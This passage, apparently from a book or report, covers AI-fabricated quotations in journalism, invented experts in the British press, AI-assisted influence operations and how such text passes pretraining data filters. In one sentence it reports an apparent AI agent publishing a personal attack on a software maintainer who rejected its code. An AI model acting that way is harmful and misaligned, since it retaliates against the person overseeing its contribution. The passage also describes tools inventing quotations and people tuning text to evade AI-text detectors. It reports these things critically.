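A reader who looks up Tessaly Ridge, the fictional consultancy mentioned at the start, finds nothing and may become suspicious. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation is a well-known organisation, so the reader also has to look for Mikko Kopponen on its staff page.

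### Words that real people never said

The foundation's real staff have had similar trouble. In June 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer covered a lawsuit that accused Microsoft of training AI on pirated books. The story quoted the foundation's Corynne McSherry and linked to an article she had never written. Its author, the site's founder and editor-in-chief, used the quotation again in two later stories. When the foundation complained, he replied that he used AI tools for research and citations and had not checked their output well enough. In 2024 the Associated Press reported a similar case, in which a newspaper reporter in Wyoming filed at least seven stories with AI-generated quotations from six people.

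In October 2025, staff at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, set up an AI agent to check web alerts for news sites that cited their research. Within a week, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia, and the agent began to find unfamiliar sites that quoted the centre's director, "Dr. Emily Bell", about it. Bell is a professor but has no PhD, and she had not said any of the things they quoted.

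CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) includes one of these quotations, which says AI "could be transformative" but raises questions about accountability and ethics. Almost any commentator could have said this about almost any product, so its only value came from Bell's name. The site that ran it had also stolen the byline of a real journalist who had worked for the Washington Post and Politico. Another site credited the Tow Center with statistics from reports the centre had never published. The centre had no reason to think any of the sites drew many readers.

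Nobody has established what software produced the Bell quotations, or what instructions it received. In other cases the writers have described what they did, and mostly they wanted help with real sources. Their accounts are easier to understand with some knowledge of how a model handles a request for a quotation.

A language model writes a quotation one token at a time, as it writes everything else, rather than copying it the way a word processor does. If the source is in its context, the source's exact words are usually the most probable continuation, and the model reproduces them. But a smoother version of the sentence may also be probable, and once one word differs, the words after it can differ too. The model also generates the quotation marks as tokens, placing them where quotations usually have them, and nothing in the basic procedure compares the words inside them with the source.

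If the source is missing from the model's context, perhaps because a website blocks AI tools, the model can still write a sentence that the person might have said. The output doesn't always include a warning that the page failed to open. Readers can't tell from the output alone whether a quotation is exact, reworded or invented.

On 13 February 2026, the American technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh that attributed to his blog several sentences that did not appear there. Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. He had turned down a piece of code from an apparent AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of the false quotations, a warning that "the boundary between human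 intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Both a missing source and a reworded one were later suggested as explanations for the false quotations.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, guessed that the authors had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations. His blog blocks AI crawlers, so he supposed that the tool had failed to open the page and had made the quotations up. But Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, said he had first tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reports his explanation that the tool refused to process the post because it described harassment. Edwards, who was working from bed with a fever, then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and mistook the resulting paraphrase for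 Shambaugh's own words.

Edwards's account is better evidence than Shambaugh's, because Edwards knew what he had done and Shambaugh was guessing. It is also more worrying, because it means ChatGPT had the real text in its context and Edwards still ended up with sentences Shambaugh had never written. Searching the blog post for any of those sentences would have exposed the error in seconds.

Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article and noted that the site bans AI-generated material unless the article labels it and presents it as a demonstration. Edwards lost his job, according to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He maintained that he and his co-author had written the article's text themselves. A writer can believe that and still break the rule if only the quotations are AI-generated.

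Peter Vandermeersch led the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish arm of Mediahuis, a European newspaper publisher. In October 2025 he began a newsletter about journalism, for which he relied on AI summaries. NRC investigated it and reported false quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). Vandermeersch and Mediahuis agreed to suspend the fellowship in journalism and society that the company had given him.

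In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch said that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool to summarise reports, and had then worked from the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. He also admitted that he had known for some time that some quotations were wrong and had not corrected them. The Irish Times (2026) noted that he had previously written about made-up people quoted in British newspapers.

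One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted rejected the idea that the quotations were paraphrases. Vandermeersch had written about a Columbia Journalism Review issue on the future of journalism and attributed remarks to eight people. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) says that none of these experts appeared anywhere in the project. The article's writer, one of the eight, looked for a possible source for a remark about "immersive knowledge" and found none. A paraphrase needs an original, so if the tools supplied both the speakers and their words, presenting the words as paraphrases would have left the attributions just as false.

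Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within a week, a New York Times reporter had found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper examined. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the Times article, shows how much they varied:

- Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, had never said the sentences about AI as a mirror that the book credited to her.
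- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words in a radio interview, but the book cited one of her own books.
- Lee McIntyre, a philosopher who writes about truth, had written the first part of a quotation but not the second. He said that the idea fitted his work.
- Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that two quotations did not appear in the book that Rosenbaum cited and were also wrong about emotions.

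These errors would mislead readers to very different degrees. The Broussard quotation has the wrong reference but is still good evidence of what she thinks. The McIntyre quotation roughly conveys his views, but in words he didn't use. The Barrett quotations lend her authority to claims she rejects. A reader can't tell which kind of error a passage contains without finding the original.

Rosenbaum first described the problem as a handful of quotations. In October, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) put the count at 26. The book had more than 400 citations and had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He says the obvious AI errors, such as dead links and false DOIs, were easy to catch, but some that read well survived. Editors who remove only what looks wrong will therefore miss the most convincing fakes.

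Rosenbaum also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. Stephen Glass's fact-checkers didn't have this problem. Even after a checker has approved a quotation against a genuine recording, an AI asked to polish the chapter could change the words inside the quotation marks, so quotations have to be checked after the last AI edit.

His article contains one more doubtful attribution. Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI", but ChatGPT's output isn't a statement of company policy.

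A writer who takes quotations from an AI tool without checking them can have a high λ, the "lie factor" in the earlier calculation, without lying. A good reputation therefore offers less protection than it used to. Vandermeersch had run a serious newspaper for years, and nobody has suggested that Edwards meant to deceive anyone.

### Companies and projects that outsiders cannot check

Shambaugh and Swisher could say at once that a quotation was false. A false claim about what an organisation does with AI is harder to refute, because often no single person knows everything the organisation does.

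KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on AI agents and later withdrew it. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations and counted only five as accurate. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations disputed the report's claims.

GPTZero sells tools for finding such problems, so it benefits when it finds one. But anyone can repeat its check of the citations, and the objections from UBS and the health service don't depend on its count. The 40 citations it counted as inaccurate may not all refer to invented sources, because a citation is also inaccurate if a real source doesn't support the claim. The count also doesn't prove that a language model wrote the citations.

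In May 2026 Techdirt reported that South Africa's government had withdrawn an AI policy, which it had used AI to write, because the citations were fake.

A claim that a bank has cut its costs with AI agents is harder to check than a citation, which anyone can look up. The bank's staff and suppliers may have signed confidentiality agreements. "Agent" can mean anything from a simple chatbot to a system that completes long tasks alone, so two honest employees could disagree about whether the bank uses agents. The size of any saving also depends on what the bank compared its costs with, and few companies publish those figures.

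Finding no trace of a project is therefore only weak evidence that it was invented. Suppose 90% of invented projects and 70% of real ones leave no public trace. Finding none would raise the probability of invention from 50% to only 56%, a much smaller increase than in the earlier examples of an analyst and a software company.

Asking the organisation works better, although its answer also needs interpreting. A press office may not know about a small trial in one department, and a denial may concern only how the project was described. An organisation also has little reason to correct a stranger who praises its use of AI. A false story of success could therefore last much longer than a false story of failure, which the organisation would want to deny.

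In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about an AI tool in the materials laboratory of a large American firm. The paper did not name the firm, so readers could not ask it about the results. According to the paper, the firm had introduced the tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, which would have allowed a fair comparison between those who had it and those still waiting. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

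In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy rules, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether the laboratory existed or how the data came about. MIT did not attribute the problem to a language model, and a person can write a convincing study of an unnamed company without one.

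Economists often agree not to name the firms that give them data, so the missing company name in Toner-Rodgers's paper did not look strange. The precise figures may also have made the paper more believable, as the plaid sofa and the rubber plant did for Janet Cooke's story. UBS and the National Health Service could object to KPMG's claims because they recognised themselves in the report, but a company that did not recognise itself in Toner-Rodgers's paper would have assumed that the paper was about another company and had no reason to object.

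## How invented experts get published

Benj Edwards and Steven Rosenbaum got their false quotations from software they had chosen to use. A company that wants a newspaper to mention it can also pitch an invented expert to reporters by email. Drew Cloud, one such expert, reached American reporters this way before ChatGPT existed, and language models have since made such experts much easier to run.

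### From a reporter's request to a clipping

By early 2025 Barbara Santini was probably one of the most quoted psychologists in Britain. Vogue, the Guardian, Newsweek and many others had printed her comments, on subjects from white lies to how often to change a pillow. In April Press Gazette, a trade publication for the British news industry, asked whether she was real.

Journalists who had quoted Santini said they found her by posting a request on ResponseSource, a journalist-request service. Companies and public relations agencies subscribe to such services, and the agencies often forward requests to their clients. Once someone replies, the conversation moves to email, which ResponseSource can't monitor.

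Replies to journalists' requests come quickly. Laura Purkess, a consumer editor at The Sun, described a publicist with no surname or agency name who often sent three or more finished comments within an hour of a request, on almost any subject. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) describes a similar experience from the year before, when its writer used ResponseSource to ask for a personal trainer who could explain how heat affects athletes. The first reply came from Dr Charlotte Cremers, who claimed to be a London GP. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the person behind Cremers may well not have used it.

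Cremers offered comments in return for a link to Peaches and Screams, an online sex-toy shop. Santini's main online presence was a profile on the shop's website. If a national newspaper printed a comment from either of them, the shop could get a mention or a link, and the expert got a clipping. A reporter who later looked Santini up would have found many such clippings, which seemed to show that other newsrooms had checked her, but those newsrooms had dealt with her by email too.

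Each organisation relied on another to do the checking. In *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts*, Waugh reports that Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, said its journalists trusted request services and agencies to verify their experts. ResponseSource ran background checks on the organisations that signed up. Tom Ritchie, president of its parent company, said the expert that Press Gazette had exposed got through because the organisation behind the profile also had genuine spokespeople.

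Ritchie also told Waugh that only one in 20 replies sent through ResponseSource ends up in a story. If a real psychologist spends half an hour on each reply, one published mention would take ten hours of work. An agency that needs one minute per reply with a chatbot would spend 20 minutes, and it can answer requests on every subject. Publicists with real clients complained about this competition in *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette* (Ponsford, 2025).

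Press Gazette did not show that a language model wrote Santini's comments, some of which were years old, and it did not at first claim that she was invented. It could not find her on the professional registers of psychologists, but she could legally call herself a psychologist without being on one. British law protects titles such as "clinical psychologist", but not "psychologist" alone. The evidence against Cremers is much stronger, because a practising GP has to be on the medical register and Byline Times could not find her there.

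When the magazine asked for credentials, someone calling herself Barbara S threatened on WhatsApp to sue, but no lawyer's letter followed. By June, Press Gazette was stating as fact that Santini did not exist. A former employee of the shop said in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) that staff knew Cremers and several other experts were fictional. He said only that Santini never took calls or met anyone, and that there could be "something unusual about her". She is very probably an invention, but the published evidence is circumstantial.

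### How many there are

In January 2026, Press Gazette listed more than 50 apparently nonexistent experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in the British press. Waugh (2026) explains in *Named* that the list leaves out real people who exaggerate what they know. It includes only cases that the magazine and its informants had found, so its totals are minimums and don't show how common invented experts are.

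A few operations account for much of the total. MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, three related companies that help people find tradespeople, supplied more than 20 of the experts. *Cision investigates and MyJobQuote maintains silence over fake experts network* (Waugh, 2025) reported over 600 published pieces with advice from MyJobQuote's network. *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that one gardener, Fiona Jenkins, appeared 170 times in three years, though there were no photographs online of her in a garden.

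*Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), published by Press Gazette in February, came closer to measuring a rate. NeoMam Studios, a public relations firm that campaigns against deception in its industry, searched The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star for phrases such as "expert warns" and "expert recommends", and took the 50 most recent articles from each. Press Gazette then looked for the experts in those 250 articles.

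Press Gazette's article first reported 27 experts who did not exist or whom the magazine could not verify. Van Bokhoven (2026) repeated that figure on a public relations agency's blog the next day. Two weeks later, the article's count was 24. Press Gazette had by then removed at least one person from its list, Jessica Leoni, who comments for a dating site for married people. The site had objected that she had 14 years' experience in the business and that it had not supplied the photograph of a porn actress that a newspaper printed beside her name.

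Roughly one article in ten had an expert whom nobody could trace, but this rate can't be generalised to the whole British press. Press Gazette chose the five titles because it had already caught them publishing such experts. The search phrases also favour quick consumer stories, which rely heavily on emailed comment. A sample of court reports or foreign news would probably contain far fewer invented experts.

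Some of the 24 do not exist, some may be real people with no online presence, and some were never named, such as a "pilot" who told Mirror readers when to book flights. But the count excludes real people speaking far outside their field, such as an e-commerce specialist at a carpet company who gave advice on pest control. Publishers had also begun deleting suspect articles before the sample was complete, which may have lowered the count.

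Reach said that many of the examples predated its stricter rules. But new cases kept appearing, and much the same method still worked seventeen months after the Santini story. In September 2026, Waugh (2026) reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* on Dr Eleni Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist in Cyprus. She had appeared more than 30 times in recent months, in one case to explain which wall colour would calm an anxious dog. She was "expert in residence" for a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and her profiles on other sites all led back to it. Qwoted, an American request service, removed her after finding that her details were false.

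### Invented experts on AI

Few documented cases involve comment on AI or technology. The clearest is again that of Santini, whom the BBC quoted in an article about how an AI system responded to Rorschach inkblots. She said that an AI's answers may resemble a person's because "its training data mirrors our collective visual culture", a sensible remark that many real researchers could have made. The BBC removed the article after Press Gazette contacted its author.

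Other cases involve bylines rather than quoted sources. Articles about advertising technology, Big Data and pet-sitting appeared under the name Grace Carter, of an essay-writing company called UK Writings. Press Gazette thinks it highly likely that she does not exist (Waugh, 2026, *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content*).

Sadie Ann Williamson, a self-described blockchain expert, had dozens of articles on sites such as VentureBeat and Entrepreneur, including one on cloud computing security. Her consultancy lists an address in a New Zealand shopping area, and nobody there answered Press Gazette's messages. Hacker Noon and Information Age took down articles by Williamson or three other writers whom Press Gazette could not verify, after the magazine made the inquiries described in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*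 (Waugh, 2026). Two of the four appear in case studies on the website of Inbound Junction, an agency that promotes cryptocurrency companies. Two agencies denied employing the writers, according to *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026). Press Gazette had earlier raised the same doubts about four other finance writers, whom *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes as promoters of particular coins.

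Investors who pay firms called expert networks to put them in touch with specialists face a related problem. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that these firms are adding identity checks and questions designed to expose AI avatars.

The small number of cases doesn't show that invented experts are rare in writing about AI. Press Gazette mostly followed tips about consumer journalism, where the companies involved sold vapes, plumbing and home repairs. Its one systematic sample did not focus on technology articles.

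### What the companies gain

Google treats a link from another site partly as a recommendation, and a link from a national newspaper counts for a lot. A shop that gets these links can rise in search results for its products. Newspapers rarely link to a vape shop for its own sake, but they will name the employer of a psychologist or gardener who has something useful to say.

Google also tells site owners that it values experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust (E-E-A-T). Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, who works for a gambling-industry publisher, gave a conference talk in 2025 called "Fake EEAT Till You Make EEAT". She told Waugh that a flower shop can easily find a real person to put their name to its articles, but a casino site struggles to and sometimes has "no choice" but to invent one.

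In May 2025 Google amended its guidelines to penalise sites with made-up author profiles. Byrne took this as proof that profiles affect rankings, although Google denies that they do. The amendment shows only that Google regards a fake profile as a sign of a bad page. Still, the scheme can continue as long as the companies believe it works.

A newer motive is to appear in the answers of chatbots that search the web. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024) tested ways of rewriting a page so that an AI answer would draw on it more. The researchers gave a language model the rewritten page along with competing pages, then measured how much of the answer cited each page and how early those citations appeared. Adding quotations and adding statistics were among the most effective changes, and the best methods raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%. A company that follows this advice needs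 quotations, which it can get faster by inventing an expert than by interviewing one.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025) later tested rewriting methods of this kind and found that most did little, some made matters worse, and the gains shrank as more competitors used them. Moving a page nearer the top of the list of sources given to the model helped more. If that is right, an invented expert helps mainly in the old way, by earning the company a newspaper link that lifts its page in search results. A chatbot that relies on those results is then more likely to read the page.

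It is unknown how many companies invent experts with chatbots in mind. Byrne and the former shop employee both talked to Waugh about Google's rankings, and Cremers was at work before AI search was common. But Waugh and Ponsford say the agencies in their sample wanted brand mentions as well as links. The agencies may have wanted them because a mention without a link could plausibly affect what a chatbot writes about the brand, but this is a guess.

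### Publishers with no reporter to fool

A company that owns a website can publish invented experts without having to fool a reporter. Brown Brothers Media bought sites including VegOut and Space Daily, laid off dozens of writers and published large numbers of AI-generated articles, according to an investigation by the technology site Futurism, summarised in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that one of the bylines on Space Daily belonged to a NASA engineer whom the company had made up.

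Justin Brown of Brown Brothers admitted that before May 2026 the company's sites used bylines that did not identify real people, and that some biographies listed false credentials. He said human editors now approve every article. Futurism found that the sites still seemed to publish fully AI-generated pieces, including personal essays, under names such as "Space Daily Editorial Team". An April article on Space Daily opened with a line of chatbot output, "Now I have all the verified sources I need."

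This is probably the easiest way to publish an invented expert, because the site's owner has no wish to catch one. Readers may also struggle to recognise a site like Space Daily as a content farm, since it had real writers and presumably a reputation before the sale.

Fake freelance writers are often exposed when they try to get paid. Wired grew suspicious of a contributor called Margaux Blanchard after an unusual request for payment. Most of Blanchard's published articles contained case studies of named people whom Press Gazette could not trace. The Mississippi Free Press noticed that the name on a columnist's invoice did not match the byline, and then found that the columnist's social media links were dead. Fake experts who comment for free don't send invoices, so publications can't catch them this way.

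Political operations may not need a fee either. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iran-based group that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven fictitious freelance writers, most of them supposedly American. The articles largely criticised US policy and the war with Iran.

*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) explains how the group worked. The group gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission guidelines, and asked how well the draft fit them. After approving the suggested changes, it asked for a covering email to the editor. It also had ChatGPT write a professional biography for one author, Michael Harrison, who had accounts on three platforms. An editor who looked him up could have found earlier articles and several matching profiles, all produced by the group.

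The Washington Post traced a column by another of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, to the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with columns for years. He found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known who he was either. As with Santini, each party had assumed someone else knew the author.

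These columns misled readers about who was speaking, so readers could not allow for the author's interests, although, as Mina points out, they did not necessarily learn anything false about the war. OpenAI could see the group's requests to ChatGPT, so its account of how the group prepared the articles is better evidence than an outsider's inference from the published text. The count of almost 100 includes only the articles OpenAI identified.

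### What the new checks catch

Since 2025 publishers and request services have introduced several checks. The request services screen people before a reporter hears from them. One service, Qwoted, uses Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and flags accounts that send an unusual number of pitches in a day. Qwoted told Waugh that it finds about 15 violations a day and stops about 50 would-be clients a day from signing up. It banned the profile of James Allen, a finance expert who had failed its identity checks and had appeared dozens of times in outlets such as CBS News.

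An AI-text detector catches people who paste a chatbot's answer straight into a reply, but it doesn't show whether the person named at the bottom exists. Qwoted also let the people sending pitches use its detector. Its chief executive, Dan Simon, found that the most enthusiastic users were bad actors, who kept adjusting their text until it scored as fully human. The service has since limited their access. A detector may also exclude a real specialist who used AI to tidy up rough notes, perhaps because English is not their first language. Some reporters told Simon they had no objection to comments prepared this way.

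Vetting by hand can exclude most applicants. Pressflow, a small British service, rejected 25 of 37 people who signed up within hours of a colleague sharing its link on X. That one burst is weak evidence about its usual applicants, and nobody knows how many of the 25 were real.

Yahoo News now requires writers to fill in a form with a LinkedIn page and a website for every new interviewee. This would have stopped Santini, for whom Press Gazette could find no LinkedIn page, but not Nicolaou, who had a LinkedIn profile and a company website. Byrne says the best fake profiles are almost undetectable.

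The form also works against real experts who keep off the internet. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed interviewees are invented, and the form exposes 40 of them. If one real expert in ten has no LinkedIn page or website, a strict editor would also turn away 95 of the 950 real experts. A phone call to the expert's employer or professional register would confirm that many of them are real.

Reach keeps a blacklist of known offenders and a directory of trusted agencies. The blacklist can stop a name such as Fiona Jenkins, which had already appeared 170 times, from appearing again, but it can't stop a new name. Agencies also change their email addresses to get around blocks, and some invent publicists. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that a firm called Movchan Agency had pitched stories through a roster of fictional publicists.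 The directory is not fully reliable either, since Reach said that some established agencies it used to trust had recently sent it fake quotations. Small agencies and academics with no publicist may struggle to get on such a list, and the case of Jessica Leoni shows that a published list of suspects can include someone whose employer reasonably objects.

Some reporters have gone back to phoning their sources. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, now calls every expert she doesn't already know and trust, after a single request brought her three near-identical replies with identical headshots. Calling screens out operations that only answer emails, and Santini had told Press Gazette that she was "unable to take calls". But a call doesn't prove who the person is. In June 2025 the Telegraph withdrew an interview with a banker who said he was struggling to pay school fees, because he had deceived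 its reporter about his identity. Sourcee, a newer request service, planned to make experts record their answers live on camera, which would be harder to fake for now but would also put off people who are willing to help and don't want to appear on video.

A Russian operation in the same OpenAI report would have passed most of these tests. Its operators set up a research organisation called the Social Research Center and recruited employees in Latin America. The employees apparently did not know who was behind it and did their research in good faith, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A reporter who rang one of them would have reached a real researcher who had done real work. To find the deception, the reporter would have had to ask who controlled the organisation, whose apparent head was invented.

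Publishers have also removed old articles. Yahoo News deleted or amended more than a dozen in April 2025, and the BBC, Reach and News Corp began taking down the MyJobQuote stories that December. Removal stops new readers from finding the advice and takes away some of the invented expert's press coverage. But many of the deleted pages now show only an error message, so a reader who remembers the advice can't learn that its source was fake. Removal also deletes quotations from any real experts in the same article.

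Publishers also miss some articles when removing invented experts' comments. Comments from Cremers were still on the websites of The Sun and the Express in April 2025, 18 months after Byline Times had questioned whether she existed. One outlet removed an article when Byline Times complained, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, still had a copy. Deleting an article also doesn't remove copies on other sites or text that an AI company's crawler has already collected.

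## How published text becomes training data

A crawler's copy of the Oldcastle article can affect a new model's weights only if it passes the filters that developers use to turn billions of web pages into a corpus. These filters test a page's form, language and style, but they don't check whether the people it quotes exist.

### From the crawl to the corpus

Most AI companies keep their training text secret, but Ai2, an American non-profit institute, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one of Ai2's families of language models, describes how the institute built a corpus called Dolma 3. About 76% of the corpus's 5.9 trillion tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other developers who start from Common Crawl use somewhat different rules, but *FLUX* (2026) describes their pipelines as having largely the same core design.

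Suppose the Oldcastle article went online in early 2024. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl scans of the web, none later than December 2024. Common Crawl doesn't visit every page, but it repeats its scans, so it has several chances to collect an article that stays online for months.

Software then extracts the main text and removes the menus and page code. This step would keep Oldcastle's name, job title and quotation, but it normally removes the addresses behind links. If the article linked the 68% figure to a survey page that never existed, nothing in the remaining text would show that the page was missing.

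Next, Ai2 removed spam and adult sites on a blocklist, pages that were very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much internal repetition or common spam phrases. It also dropped pages that weren't in English. These rules cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. The Oldcastle article would very probably pass, because it consists of ordinary English paragraphs. So would a fluent article from a content farm, unless the farm's address was on the blocklist.

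### What happens to copies

Ai2 then removed duplicates in three steps. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of what was left. If the five sites that carry the Oldcastle article yield identical text, one copy remains.

The second step looked for near copies, such as the same article under a different site's header. A standard way to find them is to break each page into short overlapping runs of words, then divide the number of runs two pages share by the total number of distinct runs across both. If each page has 1,000 runs and they share 950, the similarity is 950 / 1,050, or about 90%. If one page paraphrases the other and they share only 50, the similarity is 50 / 1,950, or under 3%. For the academic papers in Dolma 3, Ai2 aimed to catch pairs that were at least 75% similar, a threshold that would remove a lightly edited copy but not a paraphrase.

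The third step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words) from inside documents, keeping at least one occurrence. Oldcastle's sentence is only 87 characters long, so five writers could each build an article around it, and all five articles would normally stay in the dataset with the quotation intact.

Removing duplicates works best on obvious copies. It leaves rewritten versions, which look like independent reports but add no evidence. Some obvious copies may also survive, because Ai2 split the collection into 32 parts and searched for near copies only within each part.

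### What counts as quality

About 9.7 billion web documents remained. Ai2 sorted them into 24 topics and used a classifier, a small program that learns from examples of good and bad text, to score each document's quality.

The method comes from an earlier pipeline called DCLM. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), DCLM's developers took their good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written collection of instructions and answers, and from the top-rated answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples were random web pages. Ai2 added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples. A page therefore scores high if it resembles a helpful answer. An article that explains AI agents in clear, confident paragraphs should score well whether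 or not its expert exists, and a real interview full of half-finished sentences could score lower.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that for the earlier OLMo 2 models, Ai2 used only the top 10% of the web pages that DCLM's classifier had scored. For Dolma 3, Ai2 repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. In the technical report's example, pages in the top 5% of a topic appear seven times and the bottom 40% don't appear at all. Ai2 therefore removed the repetition that publishers created, then added some back according to style.

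A page's topic also affects its chance of being included. Ai2 trained many small models on different data mixtures, measured which mixtures did best on tests, and so greatly increased the share of science, technology and software pages. That might well improve the chances of an article about AI on the factory floor. Even so, the final mix has 3.15 billion web documents, some of them probably repeats, so at most about a third of the deduplicated pages were included.

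### How much of the web is machine-written

The largest measurement comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl scans between January 2019 and August 2026, and scored them with the detector Open Pangram. They also scored the English pages with a second detector, Binoculars, which caught only about 15% of machine-written text in other languages.

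Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the researchers estimated the error rates from labelled test sets and from pages collected before 2022, when there was little AI text. They then corrected the results for each type of page. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 33% for English-only pages, 30% for .com sites and about 6% for American university and government sites.

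*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites instead of pages. The study ran the detector Binoculars on 15 English pages from each of 117,069 sites in Common Crawl, and found that 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. In tests, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. The paper treats 20.9% as a minimum, because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models. Among 18,169 sites that Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025, 13.6% were mostly machine-written.

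The two headline figures are close partly by chance, because Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, while He and Govindan try to exclude them.

Some other places have less machine-written text, at least according to older figures. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were machine-written. Neither summary gives the detector's error rate.

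Studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The marketing firm Graphite, which they also cite, found a roughly stable share among newly published English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. Both can be right, because if the machine-written share of new articles climbs and then levels off at a high rate, the share of all pages online keeps rising for years as new pages are added.

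Working back from these rates gives about 11% for January 2025, just after Dolma 3's cut-off. Dolma 3 as a whole probably contains much less, since many of its 104 scans predate ChatGPT. A corpus built from 2026 scans will start with far more. None of these figures measures invented experts, because a machine-written page can quote a real person accurately and a human writer can invent sources, as the journalist Stephen Glass did.

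### Whether the filters let it through

Simple rules don't seem to filter out machine-written text. The pages that He and Govindan analysed had already passed the quality rules of Dolma, Ai2's earlier corpus. Among English pages that were long enough, about 79% from 2014 passed, compared with 85% from 2020 to 2026. The two samples differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that newer text fits the rules better.

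It is less clear whether quality classifiers prefer machine-written text. One reason to expect this is that many of their good examples came from chatbots. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus, uses DCLM's classifier and adds one trained partly on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) ran a widely used classifier of educational value on 100 English documents from each of several corpora. A fully synthetic corpus scored 2.23 out of 5, compared with 1.64 for Wikipedia text and 1.21 for FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. But the synthetic corpus's developers designed it to teach models, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would score an AI-written news article against a human one.

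Other filters work against model-written text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) runs model-written comments through standard filters to see whether developers would keep them, and one step catches text that is too predictable or too irregular. Language models tend to write predictable text, and Binoculars also uses this predictability to recognise their writing. When Ai2 tested several kinds of machine-rewritten web text for Olmo 3, all but one performed worse in training than natural pages, so Ai2 left those out.

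A fair test would run human-written and AI-written articles on the same news through a whole filtering pipeline and compare how many of each are kept. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that well-written AI articles usually pass the rule-based filters, and that their later scores depend on which classifier the developer chose.

### Text that developers generate themselves

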